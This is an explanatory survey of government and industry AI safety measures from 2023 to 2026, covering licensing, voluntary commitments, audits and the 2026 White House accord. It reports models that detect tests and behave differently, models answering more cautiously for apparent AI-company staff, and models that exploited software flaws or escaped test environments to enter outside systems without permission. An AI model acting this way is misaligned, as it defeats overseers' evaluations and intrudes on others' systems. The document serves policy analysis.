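# Safety measures for generative AI proposed by governments and developers since 2023

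## Generative models and the push both to adopt and to regulate them

A generative model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on large amounts of data to produce text, images, sound, video or computer code. The best-known generative AI product is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the US company OpenAI released in November 2022. Since then, governments and AI developers have proposed many safety measures for generative models, including licences, tests before release, incident reports, audits, labels on AI output and, most recently, limits on how capable the models may become. During the same period, many of these governments and companies also urged people to use the models more. Critics objected to almost every measure, arguing that it could not work or that its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

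### From training to accident

Developers train a generative model on examples rather than writing instructions for its behaviour. The model is a neural network, a mathematical structure of many connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections to reduce its errors. These strengths are numbers, called weights, and they hold what the model has learned. A language model, for instance, learns by predicting the next word of a text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, points out that this exercise only partly matches developers' goal of a helpful and accurate product. Researchers also often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Developers therefore discover a model's abilities, including dangerous ones, largely by testing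 it.

The main training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the run uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some laws use it to decide which models they cover. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can afford a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Each law draws that line differently. Safety measures at this stage can target the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering the data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats.

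A company usually uses a finished model internally before anyone outside sees it. Outsiders know very little about this internal use, although leading developers have in-house systems more capable than the ones they sell. A rule that takes effect only at release does not address theft of the model's weights, or an accident on the company's own computers, in the months before.

When a developer releases a model, it can keep the model on its own servers and let people reach it through a website or a software connection, or it can publish the weights, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can run or alter. The developer of a hosted model can still block requests, close the accounts of abusers or withdraw the model. Many of these protections are separate software around the model, such as a filter that checks requests and answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter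 out, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Most safety work on open-weight models therefore has to happen before release.

While the public is using a model, safety measures can include customer checks, monitoring, or marks on the output. After an accident, the remaining measures are to report it, find the cause and repair the model. Repairing a hosted model is awkward because changing it can disrupt the many products that run on it.

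### Licences, tests, audits, reports and labels

A licence requires a developer to get an authority's permission before building or releasing a model. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon or break into computers. Red-teaming has a similar purpose, but testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully and change their approach as they go, whereas a standard evaluation gives every model the same fixed set of tasks. Even if a red team finds no flaws, the model may still be unsafe. Bengio and colleagues warn that testers often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources.

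An audit is a formal review of whether a company or a system complies with standards, policies or procedures. It is external if an independent body carries it out. An audit differs from a test, although people confuse the two because an auditor may look at test results or repeat the tests. A company that promised to test its model for weapons knowledge passes its audit if it ran the test and published the result, even if the result was alarming, but fails if it skipped the test, even if the model is harmless. Auditors often check the developer's safety framework, a published document that sets out which capabilities would be dangerous and what the developer will do if a model reaches them. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

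An incident report is a notice to an authority or the public that something has gone wrong. Laws that require these reports must define which events count, and they usually call them critical safety incidents. Several US laws and bills tie their duties to catastrophic risk, typically defined as the risk of a model causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

A duty to report leaves a developer free to release its model, whereas a licensing scheme lets the government block the release. In May 2026 the White House was weighing a formal federal role in vetting new models. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, which relayed reporting by the *New York Times*, some officials wanted the government to have first access to each model without any power to block it. This would give the government a chance to test models and an early warning,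 but adding a single clause that let it block releases would turn the arrangement into a licensing scheme.

A content label marks a text, picture or recording as made by AI. It may be a visible notice, an entry in the data attached to a file, or a watermark, which is a pattern in the content that people may be unable to see or hear. A label shows only where the content came from, so a labelled video can be entirely accurate. Some AI-generated videos may also have no label.

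Most of these measures can be either voluntary or legally required, and public debate often confuses the two. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page AI safety accord at the White House that provides for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a moral commitment alone does not let regulators fine a company for breaking it. Voluntary commitments can become enforceable once a law requires companies to publish their safety practices and follow them. When Bengio and colleagues surveyed AI risk management, most of it was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn common practices into legal requirements.

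### Promoting use and safety together

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 700 million at the end of July 2025. The number of individual people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 user study, where the company counted accounts and, for logged-out visitors, browser cookies, so one person with two accounts could be counted twice. Nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of this double counting.

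Businesses have moved more slowly. Just over 21% of US firms reported using AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to Census Bureau survey figures that TechInformed took from a government working paper. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individual workers said they were already using generative AI for work in November 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that larger firms use AI more, and because they also employ more people each, this probably explains part of the gap. Some of it may also come from employees who use a chatbot at firms that don't count themselves as AI users.

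Governments wanted AI adoption to rise. The UK's technology secretary commissioned the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which told ministers to "push hard on cross-economy AI adoption" and put the possible gain at £400 billion by 2030. The plan also recommended continuing to support and enlarge the AI Safety Institute, a government body founded in 2023 to test models and since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), and called for quick clarity on how the government would regulate frontier models. In Clifford's view, these aims were compatible because clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest, while ineffective ones hold back adoption in fields such as medicine.

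The UK government published its response on the same day as the plan. It accepted most of the recommendations, according to SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, nevertheless describes a change of tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". The change shows in Clifford's suggestion that, if regulators proved too timid, ministers might create a central body with a higher tolerance for risk. Unlike a licence for frontier models, which would add a restriction, the licences this body could issue would exempt AI products from the ordinary rules of their sector during a trial.

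The United States followed in July 2025 with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, by the law firm McDermott, describes the plan's goals as nonbinding. Its headings include "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" and "Enable AI Adoption", but also an "AI Evaluations Ecosystem", a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, and government evaluation of national security risks in frontier models. Another heading encourages open-weight models, which cannot be withdrawn after release. The evaluations in the plan cover more than safety. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the plan directs the federal standards institute to examine Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party directives.

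In 2026 the balance shifted back toward oversight. On his first day back in office, Trump had rescinded President Biden's order on AI safety. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then withheld a model called Mythos from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws, and OpenAI soon matched it. By May, Axios reported, the administration was discussing vetting new models, and the Commerce Department had announced agreements to test those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. The administration also continued to promote AI. On the day of the September accord, Trump opened an AI-powered website for federal services and vowed not to "stifle" the technology.

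Developers, too, have both promoted AI and urged caution about it. Anthropic, which has argued for slowing frontier development, said it was "encouraged" by the 2025 plan in a statement archived by the American Presidency Project. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented new products, including a personal assistant, designed to act more independently. Basu also describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that contains both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

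At the White House, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, made the usual argument for reconciling adoption with regulation: "Safety is how trust is earned." This argument, which is close to Clifford's, holds where customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one and would themselves suffer from a bad choice. Both conditions often fail with generative models. Many of the harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, and a company that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

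### Acting on incomplete evidence

Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty common to all these debates the "evidence dilemma". Early rules may be ineffective or harmful and may then be hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may mean acting only after the damage has occurred.

There are good reasons for the first worry. The best systems improve from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft and put into force. Even a well-chosen measure can become outdated in that time. Computing thresholds, for example, become less useful when developers improve results by letting a model compute for longer in use. The tests that a law might require are also less reliable than they look. In one experiment, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy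 theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the unadjusted models on standard benchmarks. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a law that only required a passing score could certify unsafe models.

The danger of waiting for evidence before acting has become easier to see. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that serious risks which had been hypothetical became documented in the year after California passed its law on frontier models. Models found and exploited unknown software flaws, and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The argument for waiting is therefore weak for computer security. It is stronger for biological weapons, because it remains hard to judge how much a chatbot's advice would help a novice who still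 needs materials and laboratory skill. Even so, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 without conclusive evidence, because their tests could not rule out such help.

Developers hold most of the relevant knowledge, which makes the dilemma worse. They know what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during its development and how it did on internal tests. Some of the secrecy is justified, for example to protect trade secrets or keep a model secure, but it can also hide bad practice. Outsiders cannot get around it by building a comparable model, because the cost of training a leading one has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Regulators therefore have to guess at some of the facts if they write detailed technical rules without the companies, but leaving the details to the companies means relying on the word of firms with a product to sell.

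According to Singer and colleagues, California lets companies design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. The value of this approach depends on how well those bodies check. Its advantage over stricter schemes is that mistakes do less harm. An unnecessary reporting duty creates some paperwork but produces evidence in the meantime, whereas wrongly refusing a licence can keep a useful model from everybody. However, no reporting duty can bring back a dangerous model whose weights are already on the internet, which is the best reason for wanting some power to act before release.

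Clifford reasoned in a similar way about adoption. Nobody could be certain how far AI would advance, but in his plan he treats underinvestment as the greater risk and calls the investment an "asymmetric bet". People who want early safety rules are making the same kind of bet about harm, so it would be inconsistent to ask only them for conclusive proof. They should still estimate what would be lost under their rules if they are wrong.

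### The cases in order of date

- May 2023: proposals to license frontier models
- July 2023 and September 2026: company promises at the White House
- August 2023: China's filing and content-testing rules
- From September 2023: developers' own safety frameworks
- October 2023: the US order on reporting above a computing threshold
- From November 2023: government testing before release
- 2023 to 2026: labels and watermarks on AI-generated content
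- July 2025: Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI
- September 2025: California's law on incident reporting
- 2026: bills on frontier AI before the US Congress
- Late 2026: proposals to limit the growth of AI capabilities

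## The licensing proposals of 2023

Between May and September 2023, Microsoft, the head of OpenAI and two US senators all proposed licences for generative models. Licences are common in fields where mistakes can be dangerous. A US vaccine maker, for instance, must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its study results, a draft label and details about the manufacturer, and cannot sell the vaccine until the agency approves it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes licensing from registration, in which a company files information so that the government can keep watch, usually without judging the product first.

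### What Altman, Microsoft and the senators proposed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes him asking for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to revoke the licence if necessary. "Any effort" could cover building a model as well as releasing it. Hygo News' transcript, *Samuel Altman CEO OpenAI ChatGPT on AI Regulations Senate Hearing*, records him telling Senator Kennedy that a model should have to pass tests before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape. He also wanted audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency. The agency would enforce safety standards, so a company would presumably lose its licence for breaking them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators of both parties supported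 a federal AI agency at the hearing.

Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, endorsed the call a week later in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It wanted a new regulator to license both the developers who built or deployed "highly capable" models and the operators of datacentres that tested or ran them. A developer would have to announce large training runs in advance, look for dangerous capabilities, let internal and outside experts test the model before release, and monitor it afterwards. A datacentre operator would have to meet standards for digital and physical security, and might have to report any customer whose computing use looked like a large training run. Microsoft took the idea of reporting customers from banking, where "know your customer" rules make banks check whom they deal with.

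The datacentre licence makes the scheme easier to enforce, because a building full of specialised chips is harder to hide than a model. The datacentre that Microsoft built for OpenAI in Iowa held more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors. Microsoft proposed using a threshold of training compute at first to decide which models needed a licence. It expected this threshold to become outdated and proposed moving to one based on capabilities. It did not propose a procedure for withdrawing licences.

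On 8 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a short framework for a law. The text published by Blumenthal's office would require companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. Guha and colleagues interpret this as a licence to deploy a model, although the text applies the requirement to companies "developing" one.

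The framework also has no rule for withdrawing a licence. This is a serious gap, because people often discover what a model can do only after its release, and an authority that cannot revoke a licence could not act on those discoveries.

### One model from training to release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made the fullest academic case for licensing. Its contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them agreed with every claim. The paper distinguishes a licence to develop a model from a licence to deploy it widely. It argues that either would be justified only for the riskiest work, where weaker rules look inadequate, and that licensing the models of 2023 might have been excessive.

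Suppose a company plans a general-purpose assistant that can help scientists create new vaccines. Before training, the company would check whether the rules apply, for example because the run will use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If they do, it would need a development licence, which would require it to protect the model from theft, set up a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of the training run. Experiments on small versions of the model could give an early idea of what the full version will be able to do. Licensing at this stage also addresses the risks of theft and internal use before release.

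The company might also test partly trained copies during the training run. Once the model is finished, the company would assess which dangerous things it can do and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. Outside experts would also examine it and publish their results or give them to the regulator.

If these tests showed that the assistant could also predict which variants of a pathogen would escape immunity from vaccines, Anderljung and colleagues would class it as posing severe risks but having some safe uses. The company could deploy it only with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on retraining it, and close monitoring. If the tests found no severe risk, the assistant would need no extra restrictions. If the results were inconclusive, it would be monitored carefully for perhaps 12 months. If the assistant could design a pandemic pathogen and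 order its manufacture on its own, the company should not release it and should consider deleting it.

After release, the company would repeat a lighter assessment about every three months, as well as before large updates. It would also have to be able to withdraw the model at short notice. The regulator could fine a company that broke the rules or revoke its licence, as financial regulators can with banks.

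### Recognising and judging the danger

The argument for licensing assumes that some models can cause grave harm, that someone can recognise the danger beforehand, that an authority can judge it, and that refusing a licence prevents the harm. Critics have challenged all four assumptions.

Guha and colleagues question how much harm language models add, at least for biological weapons. They recall that a breakthrough in synthetic biology in 2010 raised similar fears about home-made pathogens, which did not come true. In a widely reported exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour to students without scientific training. Guha and colleagues found similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. They argue that controls on laboratories and materials may do more good than controls on models.

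Anderljung and colleagues accept the standard behind this objection, that a capability is dangerous only if access to the model makes harm significantly more likely. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about the facts, and these have changed. The Carnegie Endowment's 2026 report documents models that found and exploited unknown software flaws. Controls on materials would not help against such attacks, because a hacker doesn't need a laboratory.

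Recognising a dangerous model in advance is harder, and Anderljung and colleagues concede that no rigorous method exists for doing so. A compute threshold is simple, and a company can apply it before training begins. But better algorithms extract more ability from the same amount of computing, so over time more models below the threshold become dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold by a formula as algorithms improve. This would help with the general trend, but not with the unusually efficient small models that Guha and colleagues expect a compute-based licence to miss.

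Testing a finished model avoids the need to predict its abilities, but a regulator still has to decide what to test. Car makers can design a crash test because they know how cars crash. A general-purpose model has no single use, and Guha and colleagues doubt that regulators can set a good standard without knowing the application. However, a licence does not have to certify every use, and some abilities would be worrying in any application, such as Altman's example of a model being able to copy itself. Regulators can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and users have kept finding new ways to get more out of released models, for example by asking them to reason step by step. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

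Even with good tests, the authority would need the staff and time to judge the results. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, which shows that a government can license some AI products, but those products have defined medical purposes. Drug reviews are the usual model for AI licensing, and the median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018. At the current pace of progress, a developer would often have a better model before a review of that length ended.

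The authority would also have to decide which updates need a new licence. The FDA has begun to explore plans under which it would approve some changes to a device in advance, but these exclude changes of setting or patient population. People use general-purpose chatbots in new settings all the time.

Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI*, also conclude that drug-style approval would fit frontier models poorly if governments simply copied it. Their reasons include the difficulty of defining the product and of reliably estimating the probability of harm. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* favours incident reports and outside audits, which would inform the government about the risks without requiring a drastic increase in its capacity. This is the better starting point for harms that a developer can correct, but incident reports come too late to prevent irreversible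 ones.

### Enforcement and open-weight models

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan dispute that refusing a licence prevents harm. In their June 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology), they point out that malicious developers can train a model without a licence. To catch them, governments would have to monitor datacentres, and this monitoring would have to become more intrusive as training costs fall. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44.

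Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost of training Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, at less than $1 million. Their figures are 384 chips running for 60 days, at rental prices of $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour. The total comes to between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so the cost is below $1 million only at prices near the bottom of the range. Many organisations could afford even the higher sum. They conclude that licensing would gain "a few years" at most.

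A delay of a few years could be valuable if defenders use the time. Anderljung and colleagues compare holding back a dangerous model with the way security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the maker has issued a repair. The cost of training a leading model has risen, even though matching an older one has become cheaper. A licence that covered only the few companies at the frontier could therefore still influence when a dangerous capability first becomes widely available.

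Developers in other countries are a bigger problem. Guha and colleagues doubt that the United States could stop them from building or releasing frontier models, even if its allies adopted similar rules. Anderljung and colleagues would apply the rules to any model that people in a country can use, so that companies could not avoid them by moving abroad. This would give a government power over companies that want paying customers in its country, but much less over those that give their models away.

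Open-weight models are the hardest case, because nobody can recall published weights. An authority that revoked the licence could only stop the developer from distributing more copies. The vaccine assistant would be acceptable because of identity checks, monitoring and quick withdrawal, which all depend on the developer's control of the model. The authority has to decide before publication, when it knows least about the model, and it cannot correct a mistake.

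Some weights become public without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A development licence with security conditions could reduce the risk of such leaks. It would not close another loophole that Anderljung and colleagues identify, in which one developer publishes a model just below the compute threshold and another party trains it further.

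In late 2026 the best open-weight models were months behind the leading closed ones. If a US authority refused a licence to a closed model, an open model with the same dangerous ability could appear within months, perhaps from a developer outside the authority's jurisdiction. The refusal would then delay the spread of that ability by much less than the few years that Kapoor and Narayanan allowed. Months may be enough to repair important software, but preparing for a new biological threat would probably take longer.

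The authority could refuse every application to publish the weights of a frontier model, but that would also have drawbacks. Anderljung and colleagues regard open release as an important public good because it makes AI cheaper and lets academics study large models, which helps the public hold developers to account. They would still delay the release of potentially dangerous frontier models until developers can show how to deploy them safely. Guha and colleagues warn that less openness may leave flaws undiscovered. In the United States, developers might also challenge a publication ban in court as a restriction on free speech. Licensing is therefore most defensible for a dangerous capability that only a few closed models have, and becomes less defensible as open models gain the same capability.

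### Incumbents and regulatory capture

Altman and Microsoft were asking for rules that their own companies could probably satisfy, and critics suspected that licences would protect these incumbents from competition. Guha and colleagues point to the pharmaceutical industry, where the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was $1.141 billion. That sum covers all research and development, so it does not show how much licensing adds. The concern is still reasonable, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers, testers and security staff over more revenue than a small one.

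Less competition could also create safety problems. Kapoor and Narayanan note that when thousands of apps run on one model, attackers can exploit a single flaw in all of them. If employers all use the same hiring tool, a job applicant may be rejected everywhere for the same reason.

Supporters reply that most small companies would not need a licence. A high compute threshold would exempt any company that cannot afford to train a frontier model, and a company that can afford it can usually pay for compliance too. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest subsidies for smaller developers. These points address the concern for start-ups that build products on existing models, but a new rival that has just reached the threshold would still be at a disadvantage.

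In July 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham instead proposed a bill that would require licenses only for "dominant" platforms with many users and high sales. Such a rule spares newcomers the licensing requirement but can miss a dangerous newcomer. Guha and colleagues note that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT.

Critics said that licences would shut out competitors and also that nobody could enforce them. These criticisms are hard to reconcile, since an unenforceable rule keeps nobody out, unless law-abiding start-ups bear the costs while criminals and foreign developers ignore the law. A badly designed scheme could well have this result, depending on where the threshold lies and whether the government can monitor large datacentres.

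A related objection concerns regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Officials may go easy on companies that could later employ them. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for this reason, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest a waiting period before officials can take jobs in the industry. Capture can also occur because an authority that cannot test a frontier model itself has to rely on what the developer tells it. Employment rules cannot change that; the authority would need its own experts and direct access to the models.

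Kapoor and Narayanan go further and argue that the companies' lobbying for licences is itself capture. They argue that licensed companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. The companies' self-interest is a good reason to examine their proposals closely, but it does not show that the proposals are wrong. Many of the academics who worked on *Frontier AI Regulation* also had no AI product to sell.

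### Decline in Washington

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). A year after the announcement, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the framework as a proposal in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems* reported that Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell also planned a bill to license the deployment of advanced models. Congress did not pass a licensing law. China's filing rules of August 2023 were closer to a licence than anything in US law.

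The idea probably faded partly because there was still little evidence of danger. Anderljung and colleagues had made licensing conditional on signs of possible large-scale harm, and in 2023 they thought that existing models did not yet have the capabilities they feared. Politics then turned against new restrictions when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration's action plan encouraged open-weight models, which is hard to reconcile with requiring a licence to publish weights. A proposal to require approval before release returned to Congress only in 2026, with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

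## Company promises at the White House, 2023 and 2026

While Congress discussed licences for AI, the White House asked companies for voluntary commitments, which needed no vote. The Biden administration obtained eight in July 2023, and the Trump administration obtained four in September 2026. Researchers have since checked how well companies kept the first set, and their findings help in judging the second, which relies heavily on external audits.

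### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The signatories intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the commitments outlasted Biden's order on AI safety.

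The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market, so a company with weaker models had promised nothing about those models. The September version instead covered any new model more powerful than the company's own best one.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on each commitment. The table gives the average scores and what an outsider could check.

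| Commitment | What an outsider could check | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, partly with outside experts | Whether the company describes its tests, but hardly how thorough they were | 35% |
| 2. Share information about dangers with other companies and governments | Membership of a forum, but not what members tell each other | 53% |
| 3. Protect the weights of unreleased models | Very little, unless the weights leak | 17% or 23% |
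| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Almost everything, since a reward works only if people know about it | 34% |
| 5. Develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-made sound and images | Whether the output carries marks | 92% |
| 6. Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and risks | Whether the reports exist, but not whether they are complete | 64% |
| 7. Research societal risks, such as bias and loss of privacy | Published research, but not how much power safety teams have | 55% |
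| 8. Use AI for society's greatest challenges and help people understand it | Announced projects, but not how much would be enough | 35% |

### How well companies kept them

Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators, using the wording of the original text. The fourth commitment, for example, became two indicators, one for whether the company offers bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses and one for whether its existing bug bounty programme includes AI systems. Two researchers independently examined what each company had published up to the end of 2024. A company earned one point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise.

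The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The disagreement was high for yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to vague wording. One indicator, for instance, was simply whether a company protects children. Meta earned the point by working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

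The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, whichever of the paper's two averages is used. The averages differ because the paper's text lists Palantir among the companies with no points, while its results table gives Palantir full marks. A company with a low score may still have had strong security, since it may have withheld details that could help a thief. However, for each of the three points, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

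The high score for watermarks is also misleading because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The researchers scored companies from the companies' own documents and excluded leaks and press reports, so the scores can be too low or too high. A company gets no credit for a promise it kept without saying so publicly, but full credit for a good policy it published and then ignored. The scores also do not measure whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

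To find out what a promise achieved, researchers would need to know what the company did before signing, or what similar companies did without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report publicly, perhaps after six months, on what they did to meet each commitment. They also recommend wording the commitments more precisely and fitting them to each company's business. Some 2023 signatories, for example, promised to protect model weights although they developed few models.

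### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a series of incidents in which AI models got out of hand during testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents too. On 29 September 2026, these three companies, Google, xAI and Nvidia made four commitments:

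1. Internal controls will monitor each frontier model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They will cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
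4. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from all these groups and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

This structure resembles how large companies check their accounts, with internal auditors, an outside firm and a board committee. It has two advantages over the 2023 commitments. It gives an outsider a regular role, and it covers models during training, whereas the earlier promise of outside red-teaming concerned major public releases. But its four layers don't include public reports, rewards for finding flaws or watermarks. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but are not among the accord's six signatories.

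Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) says it must report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. This period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

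According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force's leaders divided the work. Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for companies to report incidents. No new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI (Elon Musk runs both), and agreed on these dates:

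- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for these controls, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The phrase "will aim" makes the board review the weakest of the five items. It comes from the White House statement, which Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are supposed to monitor models "around critical areas", but Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined these areas.

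### What an external audit would involve

If a developer prohibits a model under test from reaching the internet, an auditor would first need to know what counts as compliance. The rule could require that the model make no outside connections, or that staff notice any connection within an hour. The auditor would then inspect the test computers, interview the engineers who run them and compare network records with a sample of tests. A technical team might also let a model try to reach the internet. If a model had done so before, the auditor would check whether the fix worked. The auditor would then give an opinion on how well this control worked over a certain period, not on the model's overall safety.

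The accord sets no standard for such an audit, so auditors may have to use the companies' own minimum standards. This would let a company with low standards pass easily. The deadlines also let a company hire its auditor a month before the standards exist. The auditor could help write them, but would then be judging its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an assessor's objectivity is doubtful if the same firm helped design the controls.

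The auditor also needs access. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that this could include model weights, internal evaluations, red-teaming records and incident reports. Chiodo considers access to people most important, because an auditor can do as little with a million documents as with none. Anthropic has gone furthest in granting access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

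Such close access can make auditors less independent. Chiodo expects auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to find it harder to criticise them, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating auditors regularly would help, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

An auditor with full access to a model may still not see how it normally behaves. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An auditor should therefore also look at records of ordinary use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling such records does not help anticipate new problems, so it can only supplement testing.

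The White House statement says that the companies will "hire" an auditor, which suggests that they will pay. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, though an honest audit is still possible, since companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out any payment that depends on the findings. It would also bar evaluators that a frontier company owns or that do other significant business with one. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, which avoids part of the problem.

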